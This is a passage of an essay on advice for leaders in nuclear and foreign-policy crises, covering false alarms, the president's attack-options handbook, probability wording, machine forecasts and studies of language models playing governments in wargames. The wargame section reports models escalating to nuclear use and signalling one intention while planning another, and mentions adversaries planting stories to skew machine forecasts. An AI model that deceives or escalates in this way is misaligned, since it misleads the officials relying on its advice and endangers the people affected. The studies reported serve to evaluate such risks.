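Petrov also distrusted the alert because it had passed 28 or 29 levels of checking, and he was not sure that a real launch could have done so under those conditions. Forden and colleagues think that high clouds over Montana reflected sunlight straight into the satellite's sensor, because the sun, the satellite and a missile field had lined up. If all the checks used that one satellite's signal, passing 28 of them was little more evidence of a launch than passing one. Soon afterwards, the Soviet Union began keeping another satellite over the Atlantic to view the same missile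 fields from a different angle.

Petrov later put the odds of a real attack at 50–50, but he reported a malfunction without conveying that uncertainty. A message such as "five launches, one satellite, no second source, even odds" would have given his superiors all he knew, though it might also have frightened them into acting. It is unclear how much depended on him alone, because the warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically, and officers there seem to have been calling him for information.

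A rule based on numbers would also fail against some real attacks. In January 1995, Russian radars picked up a single rocket off Norway that resembled an American Trident missile. It was a scientific rocket, but one missile exploding high in the atmosphere could have blinded the radars before a larger attack. President Boris Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Russian satellites showed that no missiles had left their silos in the United States, which probably reassured him. Forden and colleagues note, however, that the satellite data could not rule out an attack from submarines.

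### The president's handbook

If American officers had believed the alarm of 1979, they would have called the president into a conference and asked him to choose a response. A military aide keeps what the president needs to make that choice close by, in a briefcase known as the football. According to National Security Archive (2018), it contains information on war plans and emergency procedures, along with communications equipment for a timely decision. It also holds the Black Book, a set of attack options that, according to Time, staff have "parsed down" from a much larger war plan.

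Condensing that plan was difficult. History News Network describes the slides that officers used to brief President Nixon, which divided the plan into three tasks: Alpha for the most urgent military targets, Bravo for other military targets, and Charlie for industry and cities. The three tasks included dozens of further options and variations, which a "decisions handbook" set out for Nixon.

Three names are quick to learn, but they indicate only where the weapons are aimed, not how many people will die. An order for Alpha and Bravo was meant to spare cities, yet military targets can be close to cities, and fallout drifts with the wind. The names also leave out how the other side would respond, which may matter more than anything else on the page.

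The options in the nuclear war plan varied, but they were all massive and rigid, so in 1974 Nixon signed a directive to give presidents more choices, according to the National Security Archive. More choices take longer to read. Bill Gulley, who had run the White House Military Office, wrote in a 1980 memoir that the Black Book had 75 loose-leaf pages. A president with seven minutes to read it would have had under six seconds per page. *The President's Weapon*, published later by Reader Supported News, describes the options as printed on laminated sheets and compares them to a Denny's menu.

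The handbook was tested once with its intended user. The National Security Archive reports that President Carter took part in a simulated missile attack conference on 6 October 1977, and that his comments led officers to change the handbook. One trial with one president is little evidence by the standards of the TADMUS experiments, and later designers could learn little from it because the organisers ordered that records of his participation be destroyed.

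A president also has to decide whether the warning is true, and a list of attack options doesn't help with that. The evidence that ended the 1979 alarm would fit on one line: "NORAD's computer reports an attack. Satellites and radars are working and have detected nothing." That line should appear above the options, because a president who reads it may not need to consider them.

### What "likely" means

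When a decision is slower, staff have time to write, and their choice of words affects it. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA's Sherman Kent described a 1951 American intelligence estimate that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what that meant, Kent said he had in mind odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the people who had approved the estimate with him what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

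Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets analytic standards for American intelligence agencies, now gives each term a range.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

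The directive also instructs analysts to distinguish how likely an event is from how confident they are in that estimate, which depends on the quality of the evidence. For example, an analyst can be highly confident that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

The scale works only if readers know it. Wintle, Fraser, Wills and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people statements that used its terms. Without a guide, readers' interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time on average. Printing the range in brackets after each term raised that to 66%. Neither a link to the full table nor a note that appeared under the cursor helped substantially. Briefings should therefore put the range in the sentence itself, where hurried readers are more likely to see it.

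Words for probability lose information even when readers know the range each word covers. "Likely" covers odds from about 1.2 to 1 up to 4 to 1. "Remote" covers both a 1% and a 5% chance of nuclear attack, although the second is five times as great. Friedman, Baker, Mellers and colleagues (2018) measured this loss in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, using 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament. Rounding the forecasts into ranges like those that words convey consistently made them less accurate. Many analysts object that an exact figure suggests more knowledge than they have. They can address this by giving a range or stating their confidence separately, whereas a vague word leaves each reader to guess the figure.

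### Forecasts from machines

Software can now supply such figures. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares forecasting bots with professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 2026) reports that on questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Metaculus uses a logarithmic scale, so on a yes-or-no question, a 20-point lead amounts to giving the true outcome a probability of 61% when the other team gives it 50%. A lead of 0.26 points amounts to giving it 50.1%.

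A leader's staff could therefore treat a good machine forecast much like one from a panel of skilled outsiders, and could update it every hour at little cost. The forecast would be most useful when it differed from the staff's own. If analysts put the chance of an invasion at 20% and the machine forecast is 60%, either estimate may have left something out. The analysts may have secret reports that the machine lacks, or they may have held on to an early judgement. Similar estimates are less reassuring than they seem, because both may rest on the same news stories. An adversary who knew that staff relied on the machine could also plant stories to influence its forecasts.

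Strategic advice can sometimes be scored by checking its forecasts. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, compared 1,514 forecasts from intelligence reports with what happened. The analysts separated likely from unlikely events well, and their probabilities were, if anything, too cautious. Agencies could test machines on the same routine questions.

The questions that matter most to a leader are about what would happen under each option, and forecasts that answer them are harder to score than simple predictions of events. Anyone can check in June whether two governments have signed an agreement, but a forecast of whether they will sign if the leader imposes sanctions can be checked only if the leader imposes them. A leader choosing between sanctions and waiting needs a forecast for each, and at most one of the two can be checked. A machine with an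 excellent record of predicting events deserves some trust when it forecasts the effects of a decision, but that record does not show how much.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tried to study the whole decision by letting language models play governments. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues tested five models, with copies of a single model running all eight fictional nations in each 14-turn game. Each turn, the nations chose from 27 actions that ranged from talks to nuclear attack. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, even when the game began without a conflict. The nations built up arms against one another and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 that had not been through the usual training to follow instructions and behave safely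 was the most violent. Newer models have since replaced all five, so the study is now useful mainly for its method.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso, Ganz and colleagues (2024) gave a fictional US–China crisis to 214 national security experts and to language models. The experts and models broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and the two groups differed significantly on particular actions. Telling a model that its players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference. When a model simulated a team's discussion, the researchers found the debate poor and the team members in "farcical harmony". Staff who used such a simulation to test a plan would hear little dissent.

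Models also differ in what they recommend. Jensen, Reynolds, Atalan and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, tested seven models on 400 scenarios written by experts. Qwen2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller of two Llama models recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. A ministry that changes its supplier may therefore get more or less escalatory advice without intending to. The recommendations also depended on the country, and were often milder for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. Staff can check for such differences by submitting the same crisis twice with the countries' names swapped.

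*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested more recent models, with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash playing opposing leaders of nuclear powers in 21 games. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models reasoned at length about each other's beliefs and sometimes signalled one intention while planning another. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in a regional war. No model chose to give way, although some reduced the violence. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply in games with a deadline.

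The effect of the deadline is the most useful result for decision support, because leaders would ask for advice mainly when time is short. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, also list escalation under time pressure among the risks of military advice from such models. A test without a time limit could miss this risk.

Still, the 95% figure is not an estimate of how often real advice would lead to nuclear war. The models were playing to win a game in which nobody dies, and a game about a nuclear crisis encourages nuclear moves. They also played the leader, whereas an adviser has to persuade someone who will live with the result. More capable models released since then may behave differently. The four studies support a narrower conclusion, that advice in a crisis can change with the model's supplier, the names of the countries and the time limit. Staff should vary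 all three before they rely on the advice.

### How senior officers respond to advice

Whether such advice does harm depends on the people who receive it. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports experiments with national security professionals, including officers at the National War College in Washington, which prepares people for senior posts. Participants read about proposed actions with the chances given in either words or numbers. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information, although many officials fear that numbers make a gamble look scientific.

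When participants had to produce their own estimates, they were more overconfident using numbers than words, especially if they were poorer forecasters. This favours having a forecaster with a known record, human or machine, supply the figure and letting the officer decide how to act on it. However, the experiments did not involve machine advice, and an officer may treat "60%" differently when it comes from software.

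In a survey he described in 2023, Paul Lushenko, an Army officer, asked officers at the Army and Naval war colleges about AI in tactical and strategic decisions, with either a person or a machine overseeing it. He found that officers could support a use of AI without trusting it. This could be healthy if an officer approves a tool and then checks its output, but he might instead expect someone further down the chain to check it, as staff did with Maven before the strike on Minab. Wood and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Lushenko of AI's impact on strategic-level decisions in the US military.

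An attitude survey cannot show which of these would happen. To find out, researchers would have to give senior officers both correct and incorrect advice, as Kahn and colleagues did with cadets. That is hard to arrange for strategic questions, which seldom have a known answer. Past crises have known outcomes, but the officers will recognise them, and a language model's advice could draw on accounts of them in its training data. Researchers could instead plant a factual error in the advice, such as treating a treaty that expired last year as still in force, and see who notices. This would measure whether officers check the advice, but not their strategic judgement.

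### Wider choice or quicker agreement

Advocates of machine advice can fairly argue that human staffs already narrow a leader's choices. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, joked in his memoirs about officials who offered nuclear war, present policy or surrender, leaving present policy as the only real choice. A model can list twenty alternatives in a minute, including some that no adviser would want to be seen proposing. In the Air Force's trials, planning tools produced ten options where people had produced three. Staff could also have a model argue against the option they prefer.

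A leader given more options has less time to consider each one. In an hour's meeting, three options get 20 minutes each and ten get six. Someone will cut the list beforehand, so if software ranks it, the ranking may determine which options the leader sees, as it could with the Air Force's plans. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". They expect the scope of human judgement to shrink as people hand over more of the analysis, even though a person formally decides. Their memo describes this mechanism but does not measure it. The errors that different models share, and the harmony in Lamparth's simulated debates, suggest that twenty machine-written options may differ less than they appear to.

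The more serious danger is that decision support could shorten deliberation. In October 1962, President Kennedy's advisers spent much of their first day on the Soviet missiles in Cuba discussing air strikes. Six days later, he announced a naval blockade instead. That December, he said he would probably have chosen less prudently if he had been forced to act in the first 24 hours. Better analysis on the first day might have led to the blockade sooner. But a polished plan for an air strike, with timings and expected losses, might equally have ended the discussion before a blockade had found supporters.

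If a machine saves the staff two days, the leader has two more days to think only if nobody uses the time to act earlier. Waiting is harder when an adversary has similar tools, because each side may fear that the other will move first. The same fear can already leave a leader only minutes to decide how to respond to a warning of nuclear attack.

Neither side has yet shown that its effect dominates. The point at which advisers see the machine's options probably matters a good deal. The experiments on anchoring suggest that advisers who write down their own options first will be less likely to settle on the machine's first answer. They can then use the machine to look for what they have missed. A government could test this in its regular crisis exercises by giving some teams the software at the start, some after their first discussion and some not at all. It could then count how many distinct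 options each team seriously discussed and measure how long the team took to drop them.
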